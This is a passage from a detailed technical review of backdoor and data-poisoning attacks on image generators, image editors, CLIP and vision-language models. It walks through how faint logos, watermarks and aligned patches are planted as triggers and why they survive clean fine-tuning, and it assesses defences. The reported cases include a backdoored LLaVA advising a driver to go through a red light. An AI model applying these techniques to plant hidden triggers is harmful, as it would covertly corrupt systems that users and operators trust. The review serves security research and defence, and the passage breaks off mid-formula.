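Their proof doesn't apply to CLIP's comparison of images with texts, because CLIP is trained on the cosine itself, so rescaling a dimension would change the quality of its matches. Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine similarity as one solution to the problem they found. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that their warning is correct for models trained on plain dot products but wrong for properly normalised embeddings.

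They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models. A more specific concern for measuring relevance is that CLIP's training compares images with texts, never texts with each other. If Sun and colleagues encoded the logo's name, they relied on a comparison that CLIP's training doesn't directly optimise. The comparison may still work, since two texts that match the same images should have similar embeddings.

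Even when a cosine is well defined, the same value can indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that the text encoder E5 gave 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard test a score of at least 0.8, although people consider many of the test's pairs only loosely related. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) also concludes that the reliability of cosine similarity depends on how an encoder arranges its embeddings.

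Word frequency may also affect the score. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity in the language model BERT underestimates how similar people judge frequent words to be. If the same is true of CLIP, a common word such as "car" could score too low compared with a rarer one.

Sun and colleagues needed to rank several instructions for one logo using one version of CLIP, and these criticisms affect that comparison least. The ranking is more reliable if they encoded the logo as an image. The criticisms give little reason to doubt that "add a car" is more relevant to the logo than "add a bag". But they rule out a universal threshold, such as treating every request with a relevance below 0.25 as safe. It is also meaningless to call one instruction twice as relevant as another because its cosine is twice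 as high.

### Famous and invented logos

Sun and colleagues suggest that the famous logos did better than the two invented designs because the editors had learned stronger links between those logos and their products, which matches the association account.

The judge may also have contributed to the difference. Qwen3-VL was probably trained on many images of the Apple and Chanel logos, so it may recognise even a small or distorted one, but it has to compare an invented design with whatever description or example it receives. It can evidently recognise the invented designs in some pictures, because their success rates rose at higher injection strengths. However, a stronger mark may also produce a clearer copy that is easier to judge.

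The two groups also have different criteria for success. A Mercedes-Benz badge is a separate mark on a car, but with the invented designs, the attack tries to change the object itself, for example by producing flowers with large petals or a flat-topped volcano with snow on it. The judge has to decide how closely a flower must resemble the hidden one. A lenient judge could accept ordinary flowers and inflate the success rate, and a strict one could reject real successes. People who don't know which picture contained which logo could check a sample of the verdicts.

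It is also hard to separate the effect of a logo's fame from that of its shape with four famous logos and two invented ones. A useful control would be a four-pointed star in a ring, which looks much like the Mercedes-Benz logo but belongs to no well-known car maker. If the editor put this star on cars as often as the Mercedes-Benz logo, fame would matter little. If it drew three points instead of four, that would be good evidence that it was completing a logo it had learned in training.

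Fame and relevance don't guarantee that a model will render the hidden logo. When a poisoned generator planted the Mercedes-Benz logo, Gemini rendered it on only 15% of the marked pictures, compared with an average of 44.2% for all six logos. The brand's fame and the requests' relevance had not changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the generator drew the logo with blurred edges, which made it harder for Gemini to recognise.

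### How often users make relevant requests

The main tests say little about ordinary requests, because Sun and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to select the pairs in HQ-Edit that were highly relevant to each logo. The 52.3% success rate with Gemini is therefore an estimate for relevant requests only. (Relevance here means the ChatGPT model's opinion, and Sun and colleagues don't report how closely it agrees with CLIP similarity.)

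To estimate success over all requests, let $q$ be the share of requests that are relevant, $r$ the success rate for those and $u$ the success rate for the rest. The overall rate is

$$
q\,r+(1-q)\,u
$$

Suppose that one request in ten is for a car, and that every other request behaves like a request for a bag. The overall rate is then

$$
0.10\times0.45+0.90\times0.04=0.081
$$

The total rate is 8.1%, less than a fifth of the 45% rate for cars. Unrelated requests are so common that they supply 3.6 of the 8.1 percentage points. Uncertainty in the poorly measured 4% rate for bags therefore affects the total more than uncertainty in the car rate does. Varying the car rate across its interval moves the total from about 7% to 9%, while varying the bag rate across its interval moves it from about 6% to 13%.

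The weighting could reverse the ranking of the logos. Sun and colleagues found more relevant requests for the invented designs than for the famous logos, because flowers and mountains are general subjects. Suppose a famous logo succeeds in 60% of relevant edits, and 2% of requests are relevant to it. It would then appear in 1.2% of all edits, not counting its appearances in unrelated ones. An invented flower that succeeds in 30% of relevant edits, with 6% of requests relevant, would appear in 1.8%.

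The shares in HQ-Edit also may not match those in real requests. The operator of an editing service could measure the shares in its users' requests, which would give a much better estimate of the risk to them.

Because the hidden logo's effect depends on the request, a marked picture is also difficult to detect with test edits. Adding a bag to one of the pictures with a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo would produce a normal result about 96% of the time, and even adding a car would do so more than half the time. A tester who doesn't know the logo would have to try many kinds of object. It may be more practical to check finished edits for a logo that the user didn't request and that wasn't visible in the original. The logo is no longer faint by then, so an ordinary vision-language model can check for it, as the judge in the study did. But the service would have to pay for an extra check on each edit,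 and some users would want the logo.

### A test that could separate the explanations

The six objects in the experiment correspond to the six logos: cars to Mercedes-Benz, bags to Chanel, laptops to Apple, burgers to McDonald's, and flowers and mountains to the invented designs. Testing every logo with every object would therefore be a natural next step. With 100 pictures for each of the 36 combinations, this would take 3,600 edits, plus another 3,600 for unmarked copies. The starting scenes should suit all six objects equally well.

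Testing the Chanel logo on both cars and bags would show whether the match between logo and object matters, or whether cars are simply easy to put a badge on. The Mercedes-Benz logo did 41 percentage points better on cars than on bags. If the Chanel logo also did 41 points better on cars, that would suggest logos in general do better on cars. If it did 45 points better on bags, the match would clearly matter.

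But similarity and association both predict that matching pairs will do best. To tell them apart, researchers need requests for which the two disagree. Some brands have a logo that depicts one thing and appears on another:

| Hidden logo | Request for what the logo depicts | Request for something that carries the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | a bowl of apples | a laptop |
| Jaguar | a big cat | a car |
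| Shell | a seashell | a petrol station |

Researchers would calculate the CLIP similarities and keep only the logos for which the depicted object scores clearly higher than the product. The hidden Apple logo should influence the bowl of apples more than the laptop if similarity drives the effect, but appear mainly on the laptop if association does. The judge would need to apply the same standard to both images, since an apple with a bite taken out of it might count as the logo.

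A more controlled version would use an open editor and several invented marks. Researchers could randomly assign each mark to a product and train the editor on pictures of the products carrying their marks, while leaving CLIP unchanged. They would then hide each mark in plain pictures and request every product in turn. Because the pairings are random, CLIP similarity should not be systematically related to them. If each mark still appeared mainly on its assigned product, a learned association would be enough to produce the effect, and CLIP similarity would be useful mainly as a rough guide to what was in the editor's training data.

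## Training a model to plant or recognise an invisible mark

The website described earlier generates a picture with an ordinary model and adds the faint logo afterwards. Users who avoid such sites by running a downloaded generator at home can still get marked pictures. In the second scenario that Sun and colleagues studied, the attacker retrains an open generator to put the faint logo into its pictures, then publishes it on a model-sharing platform. After that, the attacker has no control over the user's requests or the finished pictures.

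In one example, a user asks an image generator for a person holding flowers, and the generator adds an almost invisible Chanel logo near the top of the picture. The user then asks a commercial editor, which nobody has altered, to replace the flowers with a handbag, and it draws a Chanel-style bag. The generator has no trigger, because the attacker wants it to plant the logo whatever the user asks for.

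An attacker who can alter the editor can also train it to respond to an invisible mark, which makes the mark a trigger in the strict sense. This approach has reached much higher success rates, though with a much cruder target.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning fails

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Sun and colleagues report that fine-tuning a generator on plain pictures that contain the faint logo fails to poison it. The generator still fills its own pictures with detail, and it either ignores the logo or turns it into a visible, unrealistic object.

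The cause lies in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise in a training picture, and its loss is the average squared error of that prediction. A simplified version with pixels shows the problem. Suppose a logo covers 5% of a picture and differs from its surroundings by 2 brightness levels. A model that leaves it out makes a squared error of 4 on those pixels, which adds only 0.2 to the average over the whole picture. If the model also gets the texture wrong by 20 levels across half the picture, that adds 200:

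$$
0.05\times2^2=0.2\qquad\qquad 0.5\times20^2=200
$$

Correcting the texture therefore reduces the loss a thousand times as much as adding the logo. Raising the logo's strength from 2 to 10 would make it count 25 times as much, but the model would then learn a visible logo. Sun and colleagues had the same problem when they kept the logo faint and gave it more weight in the loss.

The solution is to teach the generator one thing at a time. It first learns to leave a large, plain background around a small subject. It then learns the logo's shape from a strongly emphasised version. In the last part of training, once the generator has learned where the logo goes and what it looks like, the emphasis gradually fades until only the faint logo remains. Each of the six logos has its own generator.

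For comparison, they also trained generators with Silent Branding, the attack mentioned earlier that blends logos into training pictures. It needs no trigger word either, but its logo is meant to look like a natural part of the scene, so a user can see it in the first picture, before any editing.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, Silent Branding planted only the Apple and McDonald's logos, and did so rarely. All of them were visible, and the generator may have drawn some simply because the brands are common. This supports the claim that existing methods don't produce faint logos, but Silent Branding wasn't designed to. The comparison also changes the whole training method at once, so it doesn't show whether the layout stage or the gradual fading matters more.

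### From planted logos to successful attacks

When the generator had planted a logo in a picture, the logo appeared in 44.2% of Gemini's edits and 43.2% of GPT's. The average, 43.7%, is close to the 44.4% average for the website attack, though Gemini did worse than in that attack and GPT did better.

The blurred Mercedes-Benz logo, at 15%, lowered Gemini's average considerably, since the other five logos averaged about 50%. Sun and colleagues report no such exception for GPT, so the blur can't fully explain Gemini's low result unless GPT is better at recognising blurred shapes.

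The abstract gives a lower figure of 32.2%, which counts only the successes in which the logo was also invisible before the edit, according to the visibility formula. These made up 70.6% of the successes with Gemini and 76.9% with GPT:

$$
0.442\times0.706\approx0.312\qquad\qquad 0.432\times0.769\approx0.332
$$

The introduction describes the attack as polluting "32.2% of edited images", the average of 31.2% and 33.2%. This is easy to misread because the figure leaves out every picture in which the generator failed to plant the logo, so a user of the poisoned generator would encounter the attack less than 32.2% of the time.

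The share of all pictures in which the logo appears after editing depends on the planting rate, which Sun and colleagues show as a bar for each logo. In the text, they describe the rates only as "substantial", with Chanel the lowest, perhaps because the intersecting lines of its logo are hard to learn. If the planting rate is $p$, the logo appears after editing in about $0.437p$ of all pictures, and in about $0.322p$ it appears after editing but was not visible before. These shares would be 22% and 16% at a planting rate of 50%, 31% and 23% at 70%, and 39% and 29% at 90%.

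Multiplying the average planting and rendering rates could mislead even if the exact planting rates were known. If one logo were planted in every picture and rendered in 20% of edits, and another were planted in half the pictures and rendered in 60%, the averages would be 75% and 40%, which multiply to 30%. But the attack would succeed on 20% of all pictures with the first logo and 30% with the second, so the correct average is 25%. The estimates above would likewise be too high if logos that are hard to plant, such as Chanel's, are easy for editors to render. The estimates also apply only to edit requests relevant to the logo.

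Visible logos also account for 13 of the 44.2 percentage points with Gemini, so at least 13% of the planted logos must have been visible. They probably raised the average, since stronger logos worked better in the website attack. For example, if 20% of the planted logos were visible, Gemini would have rendered 65% of those and 39% of the invisible ones. The website has an advantage because it sets the strength of each logo exactly, whereas the poisoned generator sometimes makes the logo too strong and sometimes leaves it out.

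Sun and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether a picture contained a planted logo. A check that missed the faintest logos would leave clearer ones in the count and so raise the success rate. It would also lower the measured planting rate, so the two errors would partly cancel in the figure for all pictures.

The poisoned generator's sparse, plain images may be more obvious than the logo. A user who asks for a crowded market and repeatedly gets a few small stalls in front of an empty wall might suspect that something is wrong. The images still matched the prompts fairly well by CLIP similarity, but that measure may not reflect a missing crowd or an unusually plain layout.

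### An editor that responds to a watermark

An attacker can train an image-editing model to associate any detectable pattern with any target, so the model doesn't need a logo to copy. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an inpainting model that follows its text prompt unless the picture contains the trigger, in which case it produces a picture of a hat regardless of the prompt. According to Chen, Huang and colleagues' *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025), people could still perceive those triggers.

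Chen and colleagues instead used existing watermark encoders, which are neural networks that hide a short message in a picture while leaving it looking nearly identical. Normally, a matching decoder reads the message later to establish where the picture came from. Chen and colleagues needed only the encoder, because they trained the image editor InstructPix2Pix to react to the watermark directly.

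The training has two branches. In the clean branch, the editor receives an unmarked picture and an instruction, such as changing a church to a mosque, and learns to produce the correct edit. In the triggered branch, it receives a watermarked picture and an instruction, and learns to produce the same unrelated picture every time. The instruction doesn't indicate which output is required, so the editor has to learn to detect the watermark.

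As with the poisoned generator, the usual loss alone was not enough, and the target appeared for only 62.4% of pictures marked with the encoder StegaStamp. Chen and colleagues raised the rate to 95.6% by also comparing the editor's output directly with the correct picture, pixel by pixel. Training with only the pixel comparison worked equally well on marked pictures but made the editor worse at ordinary edits.

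The experiments tested three watermark encoders, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. An attack counted as successful if the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the target picture was small enough.

| Watermark encoder | Target appeared with the watermark | Target appeared without it | Typical change per colour value | LPIPS difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 95.6% | 0.0% | 6.5 levels | 0.055 |
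| RoSteALS | 89.4% | 0.3% | 9.7 levels | 0.031 |
| VINE | 55.2% | 11.4% | 3.3 levels | 0.003 |

The typical changes come from the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) that Chen and colleagues report for each encoder. PSNR is higher when two pictures are more alike, and for colour values from 0 to 255 it converts to a root-mean-square change of

$$
\frac{255}{10^{\text{PSNR}/20}}
$$

LPIPS compares two pictures by the features that a neural network extracts from them, with 0 for no difference.

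Chen and colleagues attribute StegaStamp's success to its effect on the editor's latents, the compressed versions of pictures that the editor works with. Of the three watermarks, StegaStamp moved the latents furthest from those of the unmarked picture, which should make it the easiest to detect. The table gives some support to this explanation, because RoSteALS changed the pixels more than StegaStamp did but worked less well. The amount of pixel change therefore can't be what decides success.

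Still, three watermarks are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. For instance, Chen and colleagues trained StegaStamp themselves but used the published versions of the other two. A better test would use one encoder and vary only how strongly it marks the picture.

Like logos, the watermarks show a trade-off between strength and visibility. Success rises with the LPIPS difference, and VINE, which changes pictures least, is the weakest trigger by far. Chen and colleagues consider all three watermarks invisible, but they base this on image measures and sample pictures and report no test with human viewers. A typical change of 6 to 10 levels is well above the strength at which Sun and colleagues' logos became visible. A fine pattern spread over a detailed photograph is harder to see than a logo on a plain wall, so a watermark may stay invisible at strengths where a logo would not. It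 would still be worth checking the watermarked pictures on smooth skies and walls.

Ordinary editing got somewhat worse. With StegaStamp, edits followed the instructions as well as before, according to a CLIP measure that compares the change in text with the change in image. But the average similarity between the original picture and its edit fell from 0.822 to 0.759, which could mean that the editor preserved less of the original. The baseline was the published InstructPix2Pix, so the extra training itself could have caused some of the drop. Fine-tuning another copy on only clean examples would show how much of the drop came from the backdoor.

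The 95.6% is also not comparable to the 44.2% for planted logos. Someone who asks for a mosque and gets an unrelated picture knows at once that the edit has failed, but may not notice a badge added to a car. Chen and colleagues want to prevent people from editing a picture without its owner's permission, and an obvious failure is acceptable for that use.

Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, develop the same use with the cooperation of the editor's provider. The provider trains the editor's image encoder to treat marked pictures as, for example, a black image, and marks pictures for owners who ask. The mark is the subtle noise left when a network called an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds a picture. Zeng and colleagues say that this mark withstands compression and added noise better than earlier protective changes to pictures. Many image generators use the same kind of autoencoder,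 so the editor might also refuse generated pictures that nobody asked to protect.

### Distorting the watermark

A watermark that triggers the editor in a laboratory may stop working once the picture has been distorted online. Chen and colleagues tested this by distorting the marked pictures before editing, at the strengths used in an existing watermark benchmark. They left out VINE because it had worked so poorly.

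| Distortion | StegaStamp success | RoSteALS success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Erasing part of the picture | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Added noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| Changed brightness | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Changed contrast | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| Blurring | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Ordinary compression would therefore not protect a user. With StegaStamp, compression even made the target appear for 8.3% of pictures that had no watermark, up from none without compression. Perhaps the editor responded to some compression artefacts as if they were the watermark.

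Rotation and cropping stopped most attacks, probably because they move the pattern away from where the editor learned to find it. Either would be an easy defence to apply, though it would slightly change the picture. But a milder rotation than the benchmark's might be less effective, and an attacker could include rotated pictures in the triggered branch. Chen and colleagues didn't test an editor trained this way.

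These defences would probably do little against a hidden logo. A Mercedes-Benz star is still recognisable after a small rotation, and cropping removes it only if it is near the edge. Repainting the background removes most hidden logos but may not stop a watermark, which usually covers the subject as well. StegaStamp still worked when part of the picture was erased, but repainting probably replaces a larger area than that test did, so its effect on watermarks would need to be tested separately.

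### Where a defender can look

A poisoned generator leaves evidence in its weights and in the pictures it produces. Someone who has downloaded it can compare its weights with those of the original model, but any fine-tuned generator differs from the original, so a difference does not show poisoning unless the defender can also tell what it does. The company that runs the editor sees only the pictures its users upload.

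Checking the generator's pictures is more promising because the defender doesn't have to guess a trigger, but existing tests aren't designed to detect anything this faint. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors in image generators without access to the weights. A vision-language model lists the objects in a generated picture, and the method compares them with the prompt to find mismatches, such as a cat when the user asked for a dog. It then removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt and generates more pictures. An ordinary mistake usually disappears, while a planted change persists.

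A planted logo should persist in the same way. But Li and colleagues assume that people can see the change, and their method ignores any object that appears in fewer than half of several descriptions of the same picture. The method would probably discard a faint logo before checking whether the logo recurs. Li and colleagues also found that CLIP similarity between the prompt and the whole picture usually couldn't separate backdoored pictures from normal ones when the attack changed only an object, a patch or the style. Sun and colleagues' good CLIP scores are therefore weak evidence that a poisoned generator behaves normally.

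A defender could make the logo easier to find by generating several hundred pictures from unrelated prompts and averaging them. The scenery would blur into a smooth grey, but a logo that usually appears in the same place and shifts the colours in the same direction would remain. Averaging would fail if the generator varied the logo's position, and Sun and colleagues don't report how much the position varies.

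The evidence of a backdoor is in the editor's weights, and tests with ordinary pictures reveal very little. The StegaStamp version did not produce the target for any of the 1,000 unmarked test pictures. A defender would have to test the editor with pictures that carry the watermark. This is feasible if the attacker used a public encoder, as Chen and colleagues did for RoSteALS and VINE, but harder if the attacker made a private one.

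The defender might be able to expose the backdoor without knowing the right message, by running test pictures through several public encoders with an arbitrary message in each. In the main experiments, every watermarked picture contained the same message, so the editor was never trained to ignore other messages from the same encoder. This test would be less reliable against an editor trained to distinguish between messages. Chen and colleagues trained such editors too, linking each message to a different target, and the success rate stayed about the same as they added more message-target pairs.

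## Bringing the trigger close to its target in embedding space

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the most effective watermark trigger was the one that moved a picture's latents furthest from those of the unmarked picture. The direction of the move can also matter. An attacker who wants CLIP to label every triggered picture a banana has an easier job if the trigger already moves the pictures' embeddings towards that of "banana".

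An aligned trigger brings the embedding of the triggered picture close to the embedding of the target. This use of similarity differs from relevance, which compares an edit instruction with a hidden element. The attacker can work on alignment before changing the model, by adjusting the trigger's pattern and checking where the original model embeds the triggered picture.

### Why an aligned trigger needs a smaller change

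```
Arbitrary patch
dog picture ---------- change to the model ----------> "banana"

Aligned patch
dog picture ---- effect of the patch ----> - change -> "banana"

to the model
```

Suppose the embeddings of "dog" and "banana" are perpendicular and CLIP picks whichever is nearer. A dog picture with an arbitrary patch might lie 80° from "banana". The halfway point is 45°, so poisoning has to turn the picture's embedding by more than 35°. If an aligned patch has already brought the embedding to 50°, poisoning has to turn it by only just over 5°. A smaller change should affect ordinary pictures less and be harder to detect.

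If the patch brought the picture to 40°, the original model would already label it a banana without any poisoning, and the patch would be an adversarial example rather than a backdoor trigger. The effect of an aligned trigger can therefore come partly from the original model and partly from poisoning. This makes it harder to tell whether a backdoor has survived clean fine-tuning, which is meant to undo the attacker's changes but may leave weaknesses the original model already had.

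### Matching the word and the picture

Siyuan Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an attack called BadCLIP on this idea. They first optimise the pattern of a small patch while keeping the original CLIP fixed. They then fine-tune CLIP on image-text pairs, a few of which combine a caption about bananas with a patched picture of something else.

The patch is meant to move a picture's embedding close to those of texts that describe bananas. It is also meant to move the embedding close to those of real banana photographs and away from those of ordinary pictures of other things. These goals differ because CLIP embeds texts and images in separate regions, so a picture can be closer to the text "banana" than to "dog" and still be far from any photograph of a banana.

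To justify the two aims, they use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a model's weights in the light of the data it has seen:

$$
P(\Theta\mid D_1,D_2)\;\propto\;P(D_2\mid\Theta,D_1)\,P(D_1\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta)
$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the weights, $D_1$ for the poisoned data and $D_2$ for the clean data that a defender later uses for fine-tuning. The last factor represents what CLIP had learned before the attack, so it is larger for weights close to the original ones. The attacker matches the trigger to the text so that the original weights already fit the poisoned data fairly well and need to move only slightly.

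The first factor explains why it helps to match the photographs. The defender's clean data should contain photographs of real bananas with captions about bananas. If CLIP represents patched pictures much like these photographs, training that keeps the photographs near their captions will tend to keep the patched pictures there too. The attacker doesn't have the defender's data, but a defender who wants to preserve CLIP's general abilities will probably choose data similar to the data CLIP was originally trained on.

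I find this argument plausible, but it isn't a proof. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever dataset comes first, whereas a neural network usually retains best what it was trained on last. The rule also doesn't show how close a trigger has to be to its target.

### Success after clean fine-tuning

Siyuan Liang and colleagues measured the attack's success as the share of ImageNet validation images containing the trigger that CLIP labelled "banana". They tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean image-text pairs and, separately, by using CleanCLIP, which also compares images with images and texts with texts. These extra comparisons should weaken an association that exists only between a patch and a word.

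| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.3% | 64.5% | 17.1% |
| Blended (a faint pattern over the whole picture) | 97.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| TrojVQA (adapted from an attack on question answering) | 98.2% | 84.5% | 44.3% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 45.3 percentage points is the difference between BadCLIP and TrojVQA after the CleanCLIP defence. The difference is 8 points after plain fine-tuning and less than 1 without a defence, so alignment adds very little when nobody tries to remove the backdoor. BadCLIP also kept 87.2% success when the defender ran CleanCLIP on a different set of captioned photographs, so it didn't depend on a close match between the attacker's data and the defender's.

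In another test, the user freezes the image encoder and trains a new classifier on its embeddings. The success rate of every earlier attack in the comparison fell below 0.2%, while BadCLIP's reached 99.1%. The new classifier learns from photographs and never uses the text embedding of "banana". The earlier attacks had presumably moved triggered pictures towards that text embedding but not towards the embeddings of banana photographs. A later paper reports only 76.0% for BadCLIP on what appears to be the same test, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the other attacks failed there too.

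### Less obvious captions and printed triggers

BadCLIP replaces the whole caption of a poisoned picture, so a photograph of a dog gets a caption that mentions only bananas. Anyone who compares the two can see the mismatch. *BadCLIP++*, a February 2026 follow-up with the same first author, keeps the original caption and inserts a phrase about the target. This hides the change better but weakens the attack. Changing only the captions reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 98.8% to 63.2% without a defence, and from 89.6% to 24.0% after CleanCLIP.

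The other changes make up for this loss. The patch becomes a black-and-white pattern like a QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. The attacker optimises it to pull the embeddings of the triggered pictures into a tight cluster and move its centre towards that of the real banana photographs. The attacker also chooses pictures whose altered captions are, on average, close to descriptions of the target.

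An attacker who controls the training can also keep triggered pictures close to their altered captions in embedding space and discourage changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary pictures. With all of these techniques combined, the attack succeeded on 99.99% of triggered pictures without a defence and 99.98% after the CleanCLIP defence. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 58.9%, compared with 59.7% for the original CLIP.

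The follow-up also tested physical triggers. The researchers printed the patches as stickers, put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, crockery and food packets, and photographed the objects with two phones. They varied the angle, distance and lighting, bent some of the stickers and partly covered others.

| Attack | Digital trigger | Printed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 17.9% |
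| TrojVQA | 98.3% | 16.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.0% |

BadCLIP++'s 65.03% is by far the best result, but about a third of the photographs still failed to trigger the backdoor. The paper doesn't give the number of photographs, so it is hard to judge how precise the figure is. *BadCLIP++* also describes the original BadCLIP as working from some viewpoints, which conflicts with the 0% in its table.

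Alignment alone can't explain the improvement, because BadCLIP's patch was also aligned and did worse than a plain BadNets patch. An optimised colour patch may depend on fine detail that a printer and a phone camera change. Strong black-and-white contrast should survive printing better, which is one reason the researchers give for using it. They didn't test an unoptimised QR-like patch in the same photographs, so we don't know how much the QR-like appearance contributes.

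### Moving the text or changing only the vision encoder

An attacker can also move the target's text embedding towards the picture's embedding. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) do this in a separate attack, developed in parallel and also called BadCLIP.

The attack by Bai and colleagues uses prompt learning, a way of adapting CLIP to a new task with only a few examples. CLIP receives a learned list of numbers in place of a fixed phrase around each class name. In this attack, a small network takes the picture as input and produces these numbers. For an ordinary picture, the numbers help CLIP classify correctly. If the picture contains the trigger, which is faint noise, the network produces different numbers, which change the text embeddings of the classes so that the target class fits the picture best. CLIP's own weights don't change.

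Across 11 datasets, the trigger produced the target class on an average of 99.5% of pictures from classes used in training and 99.0% of pictures from other classes. On ordinary pictures from the training classes, the backdoored model's accuracy averaged 79.6%, compared with 80.5% for CoCoOp, a similar method without a backdoor. The attack might have been detected from its accuracy on pet breeds not seen in training, which was 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for CoCoOp.

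Here, persistence depends on which component the user changes. Fine-tuning CLIP's weights would leave the network that generates the prompts unchanged. Discarding that network and returning to fixed prompts would remove the text part of the attack, but the noise might still affect the image encoder a little, since the attacker optimised it for that encoder.

A third attack uses no text. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) presents BadVision, which alters only the vision encoder of a vision-language model such as LLaVA. The attacker chooses a target image, then optimises faint noise so that adding it to any picture produces an embedding close to the target image's. Fine-tuning the encoder strengthens this effect while keeping the embeddings of ordinary pictures near their original values.

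With a portrait as the target, LLaVA described a triggered photograph of a boat as a painting of a woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. In a driving example, LLaVA advised the driver to continue although the photograph showed other vehicles waiting at a red light. LLaVA's language model worked normally in both cases, but the encoder had given it an embedding that represented the wrong picture.

On a standard captioning test, LLaVA scored 91.2 with the original encoder. With the backdoored encoder, it scored 86.6 on ordinary pictures and 1.6 on triggered ones. It also scored 86.6 under a comparison attack that added noise but did not change the encoder, so noise alone had little effect.

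The researchers then fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on 30,000 clean pictures. On triggered pictures from three datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 94.7%, 94.0% and 93.8%. The similarity between triggered pictures and the target image fell from 0.85 to 0.79. The backdoor survived this amount of fine-tuning, but the test didn't include a backdoor with an unaligned trigger, so it doesn't show whether alignment helped it survive.

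### Whether alignment causes persistence

All of these attacks use an aligned trigger, and the three that were tested against clean fine-tuning (the first BadCLIP, BadCLIP++ and BadVision) did well in the tests described so far. They also differ from older attacks in other ways, so something other than alignment might make them last. The best evidence comes from ablations, which add or remove one part of a method at a time.

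In the ablation of the first BadCLIP, the image aim and the text aim each helped the backdoor survive the CleanCLIP defence, and the two together worked better than either alone. Without a defence, every version succeeded on 97% to 99% of triggered pictures. After CleanCLIP, success was 65.2% with only the image aim, 74.5% with only the text aim and 87.6% with both, compared with 44.3% for TrojVQA. Choosing which pictures to poison added another 2 points.

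This supports a causal role for alignment, but there is another possible explanation. Optimising a patch for any purpose might produce a stronger and more consistent signal than TrojVQA's patch, which could make it harder to forget. Success rates near 100% also can't distinguish triggers that narrowly succeed from those that succeed by a wide margin. A useful control would be a patch optimised just as hard towards something unrelated, such as a bicycle, and then linked to "banana" by the same poisoning.

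The other explanation, suggested by the angles above, is that the patch may sometimes fool the original CLIP, in which case part of the 89.6% was never planted behaviour. Siyuan Liang and colleagues leave the clean model's success rate blank in their table. Measuring it would take very little work, since it only requires putting the finished patch on pictures and giving them to an untouched CLIP. It would be even better to test a clean CLIP that has also gone through CleanCLIP and subtract its success rate from the 89.6%.

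The table below gives more evidence, from the follow-up's ablation. Each row after the first adds one change to the row above, and the last column is the rate after CleanCLIP divided by the rate without a defence.

| Version | No defence | After CleanCLIP | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BadCLIP | 98.8% | 89.6% | 91% |
| Target phrase mixed into the caption | 63.2% | 24.0% | 38% |
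| Cluster centre moved towards target pictures | 84.3% | 55.1% | 65% |
| Triggered pictures gathered closely together | 91.8% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Better choice of captions | 98.9% | 81.1% | 82% |
| Triggered pictures tied to their captions in training | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100% |

Moving the cluster towards the target raised the remaining share from 38% to 65%, which again suggests that alignment helps. However, the second row shows that an aligned patch isn't enough. That attack aligns the patch in the same way as the original BadCLIP and changes only the captions, yet most of the backdoor disappeared. The captions that the model learns from also have to be near the target. *BadCLIP++* measured their average distance from real banana captions as 0.07 for the original BadCLIP, 0.44 after mixing and 0.11 after the better choice.

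The last row matters most for a defender. It accounts for the final rise from 82% to 100%, but the attacker must control the training as well as the data. Someone who trains their own model on a poisoned dataset faces the weaker, 82% version of the attack.

CleanerCLIP, a newer defence, extends CleanCLIP with artificial combinations that break up the usual pairing of triggers and target texts. It reduced the original BadCLIP's success rate to 1.6%, while BadNets still succeeded 38.8% of the time. BadCLIP's aligned trigger had survived CleanCLIP far better than BadNets' crude patch, but it survived CleanerCLIP far worse. BadCLIP++ remained at 96.3%. Alignment seems to protect a backdoor against some kinds of retraining and not others, so a good result against CleanCLIP is little evidence that a trigger will survive other defences.

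*BadCLIP++* also offers a theoretical reason for persistence. Let $L$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works well. One step of clean fine-tuning changes it by at most

$$
\Delta L\le-\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos\theta+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2
$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $\kappa$ limits how sharply the backdoor loss curves. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative, and a small enough step that improves clean performance also makes the trigger work better. The paper proves that the angle is at most 90° when the triggered cluster is close enough to the target and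 certain other conditions hold.

The measurements support this only mildly. For BadCLIP++, the cosine between the clean-training and backdoor gradients averaged 0.035, an angle of about 88°, and was positive in 75% of batches. Clean training therefore helped the backdoor only slightly. For the original BadCLIP, the average was almost exactly zero and the attack still survived CleanCLIP, so a backdoor can persist without aligned gradients.

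The bound also covers only very small steps. With the reported average cosine, the reported curvature of 160,000 and gradients of equal length, the step has to satisfy

$$
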